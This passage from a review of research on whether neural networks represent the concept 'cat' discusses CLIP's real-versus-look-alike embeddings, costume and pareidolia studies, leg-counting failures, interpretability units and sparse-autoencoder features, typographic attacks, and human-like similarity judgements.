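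CLIP had to choose between two captions for each picture, such as "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat". With this pair, the best of those tried, CLIP was right for 81% of the pictures. It did much worse with other wordings. Replacing the first caption with just the name of the object lowered accuracy to 58%. A program that always answered "look-alike" would score about the same, since 700 of the 1,200 pictures are look-alikes.

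Cohen and colleagues then looked for the difference in CLIP's embeddings instead of describing it in words. For each category k, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes and subtracted the average for the real things. To test cats, they averaged these differences over the other 15 categories:

$$\mathbf{d}_k = \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{look-alike},\,k} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{real},\,k} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k\,\neq\,\text{cat}} \mathbf{d}_k$$

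CLIP's embeddings had 512 numbers here, but two are enough for an example. Suppose real dogs average (0.8, 0.1) and toy dogs (0.8, 0.5), while real cars average (0.2, 0.1) and toy cars (0.2, 0.5). In both cases, the toy average minus the real average is (0, 0.4). If cats follow the same pattern, the second number should separate real cats from toy cats, even though the calculation used no cats.

| Method | % correct |
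|---|---|
| Always answering "look-alike" | about 58 |
| Best pair of captions | 81 |
| The direction alone | 88 |
| One caption, moved along the direction | about 95 |

The direction worked better than any caption. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain more information about the difference between real things and look-alikes than an experimenter can extract with captions. The higher figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several cut-off values and shift sizes and reported the best results. They are also averages over all 16 categories, not figures for cats alone.

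The direction also improved searches of Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images with captions. Paid workers judged the five closest matches for each search. With "a photo of a real" followed by the name of the object, 66% of the matches showed the real thing, and shifting the search along the direction raised this to 83%. With the name alone, the share rose from 23% to 78%. Searches for look-alikes improved less, perhaps because a toy, a sketch and an odd-shaped rock have little in common with one another. (The workers didn't always agree about what a real cat is. One picture that divided them showed a serval, and another a cheetah.)

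The researchers also connected CLIP to a program that writes captions. For a photograph of a real cat eating from a bowl, the program described a cat eating. When they shifted the embedding far enough towards "look-alike", without changing the photograph, the program described an ornament instead, writing "Cat in a pot ceramic cat."

What the direction represents is less clear. It can't simply mean "not alive", because it carries over from spiders to houses. It might represent something like "artificial-looking", which a network can learn from smooth surfaces, drawn lines and plain backgrounds. Those cues would be enough to identify most toys and statues, but not a very lifelike statue. RoLA also has no category for costumed people. A person in a cat costume is a real living thing that looks like a different living thing, and nobody knows which side of the direction such a picture would fall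 on.

### Faces in coffee stains and animals in clouds

Some of RoLA's look-alikes resemble an animal only by chance. People often see a face in a coffee stain or a horse in a cloud, which psychologists call pareidolia, but they usually know that no face or horse is there. Cohen and colleagues cite brain recordings in which the first response to an object with a chance face resembled the response to a real face. The brain then distinguished the two within about a quarter of a second.

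In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 web images of things in which people see faces, and marked where each face is. They tested two versions of RetinaFace, a network that finds human faces. One is built on ResNet-50 and the other on MobileNet, a smaller CNN. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 100% if a detector finds every face and marks nothing else. They also trained the detectors further on various kinds of faces.

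| Further training | MobileNet version, % | ResNet-50 version, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Human faces | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Animal faces | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Faces in things | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Animal faces and faces in things | 36.4 | 31.7 |

The original detectors, trained on human faces, missed most of the faces in things. Training on animal faces helped more than blurring the pictures, adding noise or any other change the researchers tried. They estimate that it closed about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on faces in things. The numbers in the table match this estimate for the ResNet-50 version, but the smaller network closed only 29% of its gap. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in things partly because human vision also had to detect animals. The experiment makes this plausible, but it can only show what works for a network.

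They also explain why chance faces are rare. Suppose that a face needs four features, namely two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region of the picture. Features of every type turn up at random, on average λ of each type per region. A region is right if it contains exactly one feature of the correct type, which has probability λe<sup>−λ</sup>, and none of the other three types, which has probability e<sup>−3λ</sup>. For all four regions together, this gives

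$$P = \big(\lambda e^{-\lambda}\cdot e^{-3\lambda}\big)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

The probability is highest at λ = 1/4, where about one picture in 14,000 contains a face. At λ = 1, the picture is so cluttered that only one in nine million does, and an almost empty picture rarely has enough features to form one. Real stains and clouds don't follow this formula exactly, but experiments found the predicted peak. When Hamilton and colleagues showed people pictures of random noise, the people reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and so did the retrained detectors.

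Clouds are a harder case, because a whole animal varies more than a face. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026), in *Diamonds in the Sky*, cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky. CLIP and OneFormer, a network that finds and outlines objects, found no animal in any of them. The researchers also asked people which of nine animals, including a cat, they could see in some of the clouds. In 54% of responses, people saw none.

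To predict what people would see, Horovicz and colleagues had an image generator alter each cloud slightly to look more like each animal. Their predictions were the animals that OneFormer recognised after only a small change to the cloud. These covered 28% of the animals that people reported. After participants watched a short video in which the cloud turned into the predicted animal and back, the predictions covered 55%, and the share of responses with no animal fell to 42%. The video was a strong hint, so the increase partly reflects suggestion.

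Despite this failure, CLIP's answer was correct if "a cloud" was one of the captions offered. But CLIP did not reach it as a person does, by noticing the horse and then dismissing it. A network can reject a look-alike because it never detected the likeness, and a test that only checks whether the network can tell cats from non-cats would count this as a success. The experimenter therefore also has to test whether the network detects what the object looks like.

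Training can narrow the gap between people and networks. Horovicz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Dobs, who found that networks trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects developed a human-like tendency to see faces in things.

### Recognising a costume

The largest collection of costume pictures in this research comes from conventions of the furry fandom, a subculture interested in animal characters with human traits. Many members wear fursuits, custom-made animal costumes with a full head. Photographers take so many pictures at these events that sorting them by hand is slow. In *Fursee*, Wu (2026) built a system that sorts them automatically.

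A detector first finds the costume heads in a photograph and cuts them out. Wu developed it with 24,710 marked heads, 21,800 of them for training and the rest for checking the results. It also learned from a set of 16,029 human faces, because otherwise it might have marked the faces of bystanders as costume heads. Then DINOv3 turns each head into an embedding. Wu trained an added layer to bring pictures of the same costume together, using a version of softmax with a handicap:

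$$p_y = \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ<sub>y</sub> is the angle between the picture's embedding and the stored weights for the correct costume, the other θ<sub>j</sub> are the angles to the weights for other costumes, and s is a scale factor. Adding the margin m makes the correct costume seem further away than it is, so to get a low loss, training has to bring the picture closer to that costume than it would without the margin.

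Wu tested Fursee on 379 photographs of 83 costumes. Given one picture, it had to find others of the same costume. It found 93.3% of them, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 4.8, 70% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Qwen3.7-Plus. All four scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so they may be based on as few as 60 pictures, in which case Fursee beat Claude by five pictures. The other three are general models, which received only written instructions and no training on fursuits. On a second task, sorting the whole collection by costume, Fursee again came first, but Qwen did best among the general models and Claude worst. Because the general models' ranking changed so much between two similar tasks, these results are weak evidence of which one is better with costumes.

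*Fursee* tests which costume a picture shows. Everyone in the photographs is a person, so it doesn't test whether a system can tell a person in costume from an animal. The detector learned to tell costume heads from human faces but had no category for real animals, so nothing in its training would have taught it not to mark a real fox as a fursuit.

Wu notes that most fursuit heads come from the same few moulds and differ mainly in colour, pattern and fur. An ImageNet classifier's preference for texture would therefore help it tell them apart. The system is also sensitive to accessories, and tends to treat one costume as two if the wearer has changed them.

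The general models' scores suggest that current vision-language models can at least follow instructions about costumes. They would probably describe an ordinary photograph of a performer in a cat suit as a person in costume. The difficult cases lack the usual signs, such as a stage or a human hand. Researchers have also found units inside CLIP that respond to particular costumed characters.

### Animals with an extra leg

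*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on animals with altered bodies rather than disguises. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg, 23 of them three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals such as a puma. People checked that the extra leg was clearly visible. The researchers then asked five vision-language models how many legs each animal had.

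The models were right 2.12% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never gave the right number, and GPT-4.1, the best of the five, gave it in 9.5% of its answers. All five had named and counted everything correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures, which also included logos, flags and game boards. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image hardly helped. When first shown examples of five-legged pumas, some models questioned whether the examples were valid. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later that year, did about as badly.

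Information about the extra leg does enter the model. A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into embeddings for the language part to use. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of such encoders, and it got the leg count right 95.26% of the time. They must have used open models, since only the companies can see inside the five closed ones. The result still suggests that the information is often lost or overridden after the encoder. Similarly, CLIP's embeddings held more information about look-alikes than its answers to captions showed.

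Two studies from 2026 followed this up. *Beyond Perception Errors* tested two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model. Both scored 0% on the pictures with extra legs, although they counted legs almost perfectly in pictures with the usual number. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, they scored between 22% and 35%. The training helped much less with other altered objects, so the models had learned to check legs rather than pictures in general.

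*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 554 new pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three. Sixteen models chose the correct count from four options. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, and the best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. In 77% of the mistakes, the model gave the usual number for that animal or object.

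The rise from about 2% to about 50% doesn't measure progress, because the pictures, the parts to count and the form of the question all differ. Guessing among four options gives 25%. The models tested also answered without reasoning first, and they didn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest model. But when Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four of the open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points.

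Other results suggest that models make the mistake because they recognise the animal. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the animal harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised accuracy by the same amount. Models were also much more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one, and when a part was removed they gave the usual number about two thirds of the time.

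People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, based on a majority vote of 25 people per picture. A majority vote can be much more accurate than one person's answer. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The pictures were probably easy for individuals too, but comparing a majority vote with a single model's answer is not quite fair.

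These models all identified the kind of animal correctly, since a five-legged puma is still a puma, but they then answered from what they had learned about that kind, even when the picture contradicted it. The three-year-olds who thought that a cat in a dog mask was a dog made the opposite mistake by letting its appearance overrule what they knew.

### What a fair test would look like

A literature search found no study that tests whether networks can correctly classify people in cat costumes or cats in disguise, though one may exist. The studies above suggest how to design one.

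The test needs four kinds of photographs: cats, cats in dog costumes, people in cat costumes, and people in ordinary clothes. Each cat and each person should be photographed with and without a costume, in the same place, at the same distance and in a similar pose. Otherwise a model could succeed by relying on the background, such as a stage or a sofa. The table shows the results two simple rules would give.

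| Photograph | Correct answer | Going by looks | Treating every costumed figure as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Cat in a dog costume | Cat | Dog | Person |
| Person in a cat costume | Person | Cat | Person |
| Person in ordinary clothes | Person | Person | Person |

With equal numbers of each kind, a rule that goes by looks would score 50%, and a rule that treats every costumed figure as a person would score 75%. The second rule never mistakes a costumed person for a cat, but it misses every disguised cat. The test should therefore report both the share of disguised cats that a model misses and the share of costumed people that it takes for cats. It could also give a point only when a model correctly classifies both a disguised cat and a costumed person photographed in the same setting, since neither rule would earn any points that way.

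The photographs should be real, because Vo and colleagues found that image generators have the same biases as the models under test. When they asked one for an Audi badge with five rings, it often drew the usual four. The photographs should also be new and kept off the web until the test is over, so that they can't have been in a model's training data.

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models on objects they could mistake for something absent from the picture, and its rules for choosing those objects are useful here. The object must be clearly recognisable as what it is, the thing it resembles must not appear anywhere in the picture, and the object must not truthfully count as both. For a costumed performer, the first rule means that something should show that the performer is a person, such as eyes behind a mask or the length of the legs. The second excludes any photograph with a real cat in the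 background. The third is a reason to ask about a living cat rather than just a cat, because a performer in *Cats* does, in a sense, count as a cat.

An experimenter should start with an open question, "What is in this picture?", and then ask "What does it look like?" and "What is it really?" separately. Yes-or-no questions are risky because vision-language models tend to answer "yes", as Alzahrani and colleagues point out. Follow-up questions should depend on the picture and not on general knowledge about cats, which a model could recite even if it had mistaken a performer for a cat. The experimenter could ask which visible details show what is inside the costume, or what a person would see if someone took off the costume's head.

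A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't be used to answer such questions. The experimenter could instead train a new final layer on ordinary photographs labelled "cat", "dog", "person" or "none of these", and compare its scores for the same cat with and without the costume. If the training photographs also included costumes, the layer might learn to detect zips and seams, so the test would need costumes of a different make.

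People should take the same test, with the same pictures, questions and time limit, and their results should be given as individual scores instead of a majority vote. Some costumes will fool people too. If nobody can tell from a photograph who is inside, a network's wrong answer shows only that the photograph lacks the information. Those pictures can still test whether a model can take an animal's history into account, as the older children did with the altered raccoon. In one version, the owner has just zipped her cat into the suit, and in the other, she has put the suit on a small dog. Only a model that uses this information can be right both times.

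## Is there anything inside a network that stands for "cat"?

Researchers who test a network with costumes, drawings and videos judge it by its answers. They can also record its internal activity and look for a unit, or a combination of units, that represents cats. Under Freiesleben's criterion, this activity must correlate with the presence of a cat, and changing it must change the network's answers about cats. A link from "cat" to "animal" would also be a sign of inference.

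### The cat in the YouTube videos

The most famous candidate comes from a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained it on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 computers for three days. The network had to reproduce each frame after passing it through several layers, with a penalty for having many units active at once. This penalty encourages units to respond to specific things that appear often, as cats do in YouTube videos.

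The researchers used labelled pictures only after training, to find out what the units responded to. They recorded each unit's activity on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counting a picture as a cat whenever the activity was above the threshold, and kept the most accurate one. The best unit was right 74.8% of the time.

Always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%, so the unit was a fairly poor cat detector. A unit that fired for half of the cat faces and 12% of the other pictures would score about the same. Picking the best unit and threshold on the test pictures also inflates the score slightly. But the best unit in the untrained network, chosen the same way, scored only 66.0%, so most of the improvement must come from what the network learned.

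To find what the unit responded to most, Le and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a picture to maximise the unit's activity. The result was a blurry cat's face, so the unit was responding to the face itself and not, for example, to the sofas that cats sit on. However, the researchers didn't test the effect of switching the unit off or changing its activity. They later trained the network to recognise 22,000 kinds of object. Starting from the features it had already learned raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 15.8%, but this doesn't measure the cat unit's contribution.

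The *New York Times* reported the result in June 2012 under the headline "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000", although the 16,000 were processor cores, not computers. It quoted Jeff Dean, one of the researchers, as saying that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat". The paper itself also says that the network learned "the concepts of cat faces and human bodies". By philosophers' standards for having a concept, it had learned much less. The unit correlated with cat faces seen from the front, and nothing connected it to the rest of the animal, to the word "cat" or to any other fact about cats.

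### Cat faces, cat legs and cars

A unit can also respond strongly to both cats and something unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. (InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, one of the four networks that preferred texture in the cue-conflict test.) When the researchers generated pictures that activated the unit strongly, the pictures showed eyes with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognisable. This suggests that the unit was not just detecting something cats and cars share, such as the slight resemblance between eyes and headlights.

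Olah and colleagues think that networks mix meanings in this way to save space. In an earlier layer of InceptionV1, they found a unit that responded only to cars, which it identified from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread this information over several units that mainly detected dogs, an arrangement they call superposition.

A small example shows how it can work. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent cats, cars and dogs:

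| Picture | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0 | −1 |

The second unit responds equally to cats and cars, so its activity alone doesn't distinguish them. But the next layer can multiply the first unit's activity by 0.87 and the second's by 0.5, and add the results. This gives about 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a dog. If that layer also sets negative values to zero, as most networks do, only cats produce a response.

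So two units can represent three things, but the method works less well if a cat is sitting on a car. The two units' activities then add up to 0 and 1, and the response to the cat drops to 0.5. Sharing units therefore causes the least trouble for things that rarely appear together. Large layers can represent far more things this way, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units.

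A network may represent "cat" as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many units, even if no single unit represents cats. Failing to find a cat unit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent cats. A unit that seems to detect cats in one set of pictures may also respond to cars in another, so finding one doesn't prove that the network represents cats either.

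It is also hard to tell whether a unit detects an animal or just a texture that usually accompanies it. To address this, Olah and colleagues examined the weights between units, which show how one unit's response is built from others. In InceptionV1, they found two parallel pathways spanning several layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side.

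The network could have simply added up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout wherever they appeared. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something more elaborate. This counts against Chapman's view that classifiers only check for simple, shallow patterns, at least for dog heads. But a head with a neck is only part of an animal, so the finding fits well with the evidence that ordinary CNNs depend on local shape and make little use of the arrangement of the whole body.

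Reading the weights is better evidence than correlation, because it shows how the network computes a unit's response and where it uses the result. For units that detect curves, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. It would be hard to do the same for a unit that detects dog heads. Olah and colleagues also chose which examples to describe, and they say they have "only scratched the surface" of one network.

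### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

The units in InceptionV1 respond mainly to photographs. Its human-face unit, for instance, hardly responds to drawn faces or to writing. Goh, Olah and colleagues found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some units in CLIP respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider".

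Goh and colleagues looked at the pictures and words that most activated each of 50 randomly chosen units in one late layer. They judged that 76% had a single meaning that a person could recognise, 18% had several unrelated meanings, and 6% made no sense to them yet. Because the sample was small, the true share with a single meaning could be anywhere between 64% and 88%.

They had in mind a comparison with cells in the human brain that Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). Epilepsy patients had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, an area important for memory, to help doctors find the source of their seizures. According to Zimmer (2009), writing in *Discover*, the researchers showed patients about 100 pictures while recording from 993 cells. Of these cells, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of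 those responded to only one person or thing.

One of these cells responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Scientific American reports that it also fired when she was dressed as the masked Catwoman, provided the patient knew it was her. Other people dressed as Catwoman did not activate it. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga concluded that the cell was responding to "the abstract concept of Halle Berry rather than to any particular visual feature".

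The cell is strikingly similar to CLIP's Spider-Man unit, but it responded to the person inside the costume, and its response depended on what the patient knew. CLIP's unit responds to the costume, whoever is wearing it, and also to real spiders. A "cat" unit that worked the same way would respond to a tabby, a cartoon cat, the word "cat" and a performer in a cat suit. That would help CLIP match pictures with captions, but something else in the network would have to distinguish the performer from the tabby. CLIP's embeddings contain some information about whether a thing is real or a look-alike, but nobody has shown that this applies to people in costume.

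We should also be careful about calling the human cells concepts. A cell that responds to only one of 100 pictures may respond to many other things that the researchers didn't show. If it responded to 1% of the 10,000 people, places and objects that a patient might recognise, it would respond to 100 of them, but to only about one of the 100 in the test. Because Quiroga's team only recorded from the cells, their results show that the cells' activity correlated with what the patients saw, but not whether the patients needed a particular cell to recognise Halle Berry.

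CLIP's units are easier to test because an experimenter can change their activity. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activity of a unit related to an emotion, and confirmed that the image then matched the word for that emotion better. This shows that the unit's activity affects CLIP's answer, though they didn't report the same check for Spider-Man.

They also found signs that CLIP links related categories. When they allowed a classifier to use only about three of CLIP's units per ImageNet label, a photo's ImageNet label was still among the classifier's top five answers 56.4% of the time. The same dog units counted towards "Siberian husky", "papillon" and many other breeds. This resembles knowing that a husky is a dog, and CLIP was never given ImageNet's hierarchy of labels. However, captions of huskies often contain the word "dog", so CLIP could have learned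 the association from text without anything we would call reasoning.

Goh and colleagues thought "concept neurons" was a misleading name and preferred to compare the units to topics. A unit for one politician also responds, though more weakly, to his colleagues and his slogans, much as an article about him would mention them. Some things that CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit.

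### An apple labelled "iPod"

If the written word for a thing activates the same units as the thing itself, a written label can change what CLIP recognises. In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, researchers stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

To measure how often this works, they printed a word in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and used a version of CLIP with an added final layer for the ImageNet labels. It had classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the writing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the share of pictures that changed to the intended label:

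| Printed word | Intended label | Changed to that label, % |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4 |

The writing changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The figure for "meow" is a minimum for cats in general, because pictures reclassified as "tabby" or "Persian cat" counted as failures.

A defender of CLIP could argue that "iPod" was a reasonable answer for the apple. The picture contains that word, captions on the web often repeat the words in a picture, and CLIP had to choose a single label. So the answer doesn't show that CLIP represented the apple as an iPod, just as reading the note aloud doesn't show that a person has mistaken the apple for one. This is a good defence for the apple but a weaker one for "meow". Reading that word correctly wouldn't make "Siamese cat" the right answer,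 because the photographs didn't show a Siamese cat and the word doesn't name one.

Misleading words affect people too. When the word "green" is printed in red ink, most people take longer to name the ink colour, which psychologists call the Stroop effect. But people can slow down and usually get it right. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP similar pictures, it made a great many mistakes, and it could not take longer on the harder ones.

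The researchers discovered the "meow" attack by looking at which words activated particular units. They correctly predicted that these words would change the answer, so the results are evidence of more than a correlation between the units and the subjects. But printed words change the activity of many units at once. To find out how much of the effect was due to a single unit, an experimenter would have to alter that unit alone.

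The attack also shows how a topic differs from a concept. The topic of cats includes cats, drawings of cats and the word "meow", but the concept applies only to cats. Someone with the concept can treat the word "meow" as evidence that a cat is being discussed without mistaking the word for a cat.

### Splitting activity into features

If networks store many features in combinations of units, researchers need a way to separate them again. The most popular method of recent years is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activity of the one under study. It takes the list of numbers x that a layer produces, turns it into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

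$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W<sub>enc</sub> and W<sub>dec</sub> are tables of weights. A common way to train them is to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term measures how badly the rebuilt list matches the original, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The setting λ controls how strong the penalty is. Le and colleagues' YouTube network followed nearly the same principle, but it learned to rebuild pictures instead of another network's activity.

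In the example with cats, cars and dogs, a sparse autoencoder should learn three features from the two units. The cat feature adds 0.87 times the first unit's activity to 0.5 times the second's. When a cat produces the activity (0.87, 0.5), this feature gets the value 1 and the other two get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder multiplies the cat's direction by 1 and recovers the original activity, so one active feature now represents the cat in place of two units that were each hard to interpret.

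Real autoencoders can have hundreds of thousands of features. They learn these features without labels, so a person has to work out what each one means from the inputs that activate it. Nikhil Bhargava and colleagues note in a set of research updates from Anthropic (2025) that the starting weights also affect which features an autoencoder learns. If two autoencoders divide the same activity differently, they can't both show the only natural way to divide it. The label "cat" is therefore a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and researchers have to test it by changing the feature and observing the effect on the network.

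### Giving a smiley face whiskers

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), another of the Anthropic updates, includes such a test. It covers how Claude models process two kinds of pictures made of text. ASCII art arranges typed characters into a picture, while SVG uses lines of code to describe shapes, such as a black circle of a certain size and position. The models received only the text, never the picture it produces.

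A sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer had a feature for eyes. This feature was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the "@" signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and for the code that drew circles as eyes in an SVG face. The researchers had removed any code comments that would have revealed the meaning. They also found features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats that were active across several of these forms.

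An "@" activated the eye feature only after enough of the face had appeared for the sign to make sense as an eye, so the feature wasn't just detecting a typed character. But the features could be too sensitive to the order of the text. In one SVG of a dog, drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. When the researchers moved the nose to a later line, the feature became active, although the finished drawing probably looked the same. A language model reads from beginning to end, so it can't use the eyes to identify a nose that comes before them.

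The model also made mistakes similar to those people make when they see faces in objects. After the researchers moved a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, a feature for mouths became most active for the dog's red collar.

To test whether features affect what a model draws, they gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley face and asked it to make something similar. Without interference it produced another smiley. The researchers then added a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the activity x of the layer while the model was writing:

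$$x' = x + \alpha\, d$$

They had chosen a "say cat" feature by looking for one that was active on ordinary sentences about cats. With a positive α for this feature, the model drew a face with ears, whiskers and a muzzle, in the same simple style. With a negative α for a "say smile" feature, the mouth became a frown, and at intermediate settings it was a straight line.

This is good evidence of causal use, because a feature found in sentences about cats also changed a drawing in a way that made sense. It is also a modest step towards showing inference, because the request contained no cat and the model supplied the parts a cat's face should have. But those parts all concern a cat's appearance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same feature is involved when a model states that cats have livers.

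Adding a feature also doesn't show that the model normally needs it. To find out, the researchers would have to suppress the cat feature and check whether the model could still draw cats, describe them, recognise them in code and answer questions about them. If all four abilities got worse together, the feature would pass the test that Boge took from research on Alzheimer's disease. But they might not all get worse together. Tarng and colleagues found that features linked to producing a word changed the drawings more effectively than features that respond to something in the input, so recognising and drawing a cat may rely partly on different features.

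The evidence is still thin. The researchers describe only a few selected examples and didn't test photographs. Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Is a lizard more like a cat or a fern?

A concept is also related to other concepts, and the odd-one-out task is one way to compare how people and networks arrange them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that people see photographs of three things and choose the one least similar to the other two. The third thing provides a context for comparing the other two. If the pictures show a tomato, milk and a table, the tomato and milk go together as food. If wine replaces the table, the milk and wine may go together as drinks.

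The largest collection of such judgements, called THINGS, has 4.7 million of them for 1,854 objects. They come from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). To make a network do the task, researchers compute the embeddings of the three pictures, find the two most similar, and count the remaining picture as the network's choice. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People agree with one another only about two thirds of the time, so that is roughly the best score a network can get.

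Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) suspected that networks do better with some kinds of comparison than with others. For *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025, they collected new judgements on three types of triplet. Some contained things from very different categories, some contained things from a single category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins, as two cats and a dog might.

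| Type of triplet | Networks before further training, % | Networks after further training, % | Agreement between people, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Before further training, most networks were good at telling categories apart, which is what labelling pictures requires. When the categories were very different, an ordinary vision transformer trained on labels scored 36%, barely better than guessing. Its embeddings placed lizards near plants and fruit, probably because of their colour, texture and background. The loss doesn't take into account which labels are related, so training doesn't directly reward the network for grouping all animals together.

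The further training used human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the embeddings of a large model to match the choices in THINGS. They then had this model judge new triplets of ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks to copy its judgements. Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals than to plants. (Some of the networks scored higher than people's agreement with one another because the correct answer was the majority's choice, which is easier to match than the choice of a single person.)

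The new arrangement helped with other tasks. With only one labelled example per class, the networks became more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a collection of cat and dog breeds. The networks also improved on tests where a category covers different kinds of things in training and testing, as if a network had learned "cat" from tabbies and then had to recognise Siamese cats as cats. Applying a category to new kinds is a simple form of inference, and changing the arrangement improved it. But the improvement came from human judgements, so it shows that networks can acquire such an arrangement. It does not show that ordinary training on labelled photographs produces one.

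Changde Du and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025) that models trained on language come closer to the human arrangement without this kind of help. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises their method. They had ChatGPT-3.5, which could only read text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images, make millions of odd-one-out judgements about the THINGS objects. They then described each model's choices, and people's choices, with 66 numbers per object.

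The method looks for numbers that predict the choices. If x<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers for object i, the probability that someone treats i and j as the matching pair, and so picks k as the odd one out, is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose we describe each thing with only two numbers, one for how animal-like it is and one for how green it is. A cat has (1.5, 0), a lizard (1.2, 1) and a fern (0, 1.2). The dot products are 1.8 for the cat and the lizard, 1.2 for the lizard and the fern, and 0 for the cat and the fern. The fern is the odd one out with a probability of 58%. If we remove the first number, so that only colour counts, the cat becomes the odd one out with a probability of 62%.

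Many of the numbers that this method found in the models' choices were easy to interpret. Some stood for categories such as "animal-related", and others for visual properties such as a fine-grained pattern. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists a similar mix of human dimensions, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "long or thin". The models' numbers also corresponded to activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces and places.

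This is evidence that the models group things much as people do, but it is a correlation between two sets of choices. Du and colleagues derived the numbers from the models' answers, so the numbers need not match anything the models use internally. Both models were also trained on a lot of text in which people call cats animals and tomatoes food, which may be enough to produce the grouping. But text doesn't seem to be enough for everything. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from language models to predict people's choices in THINGS. The predictions matched people's choices less closely than people matched each other, and the representations seemed to differ from human judgements especially on visual properties.

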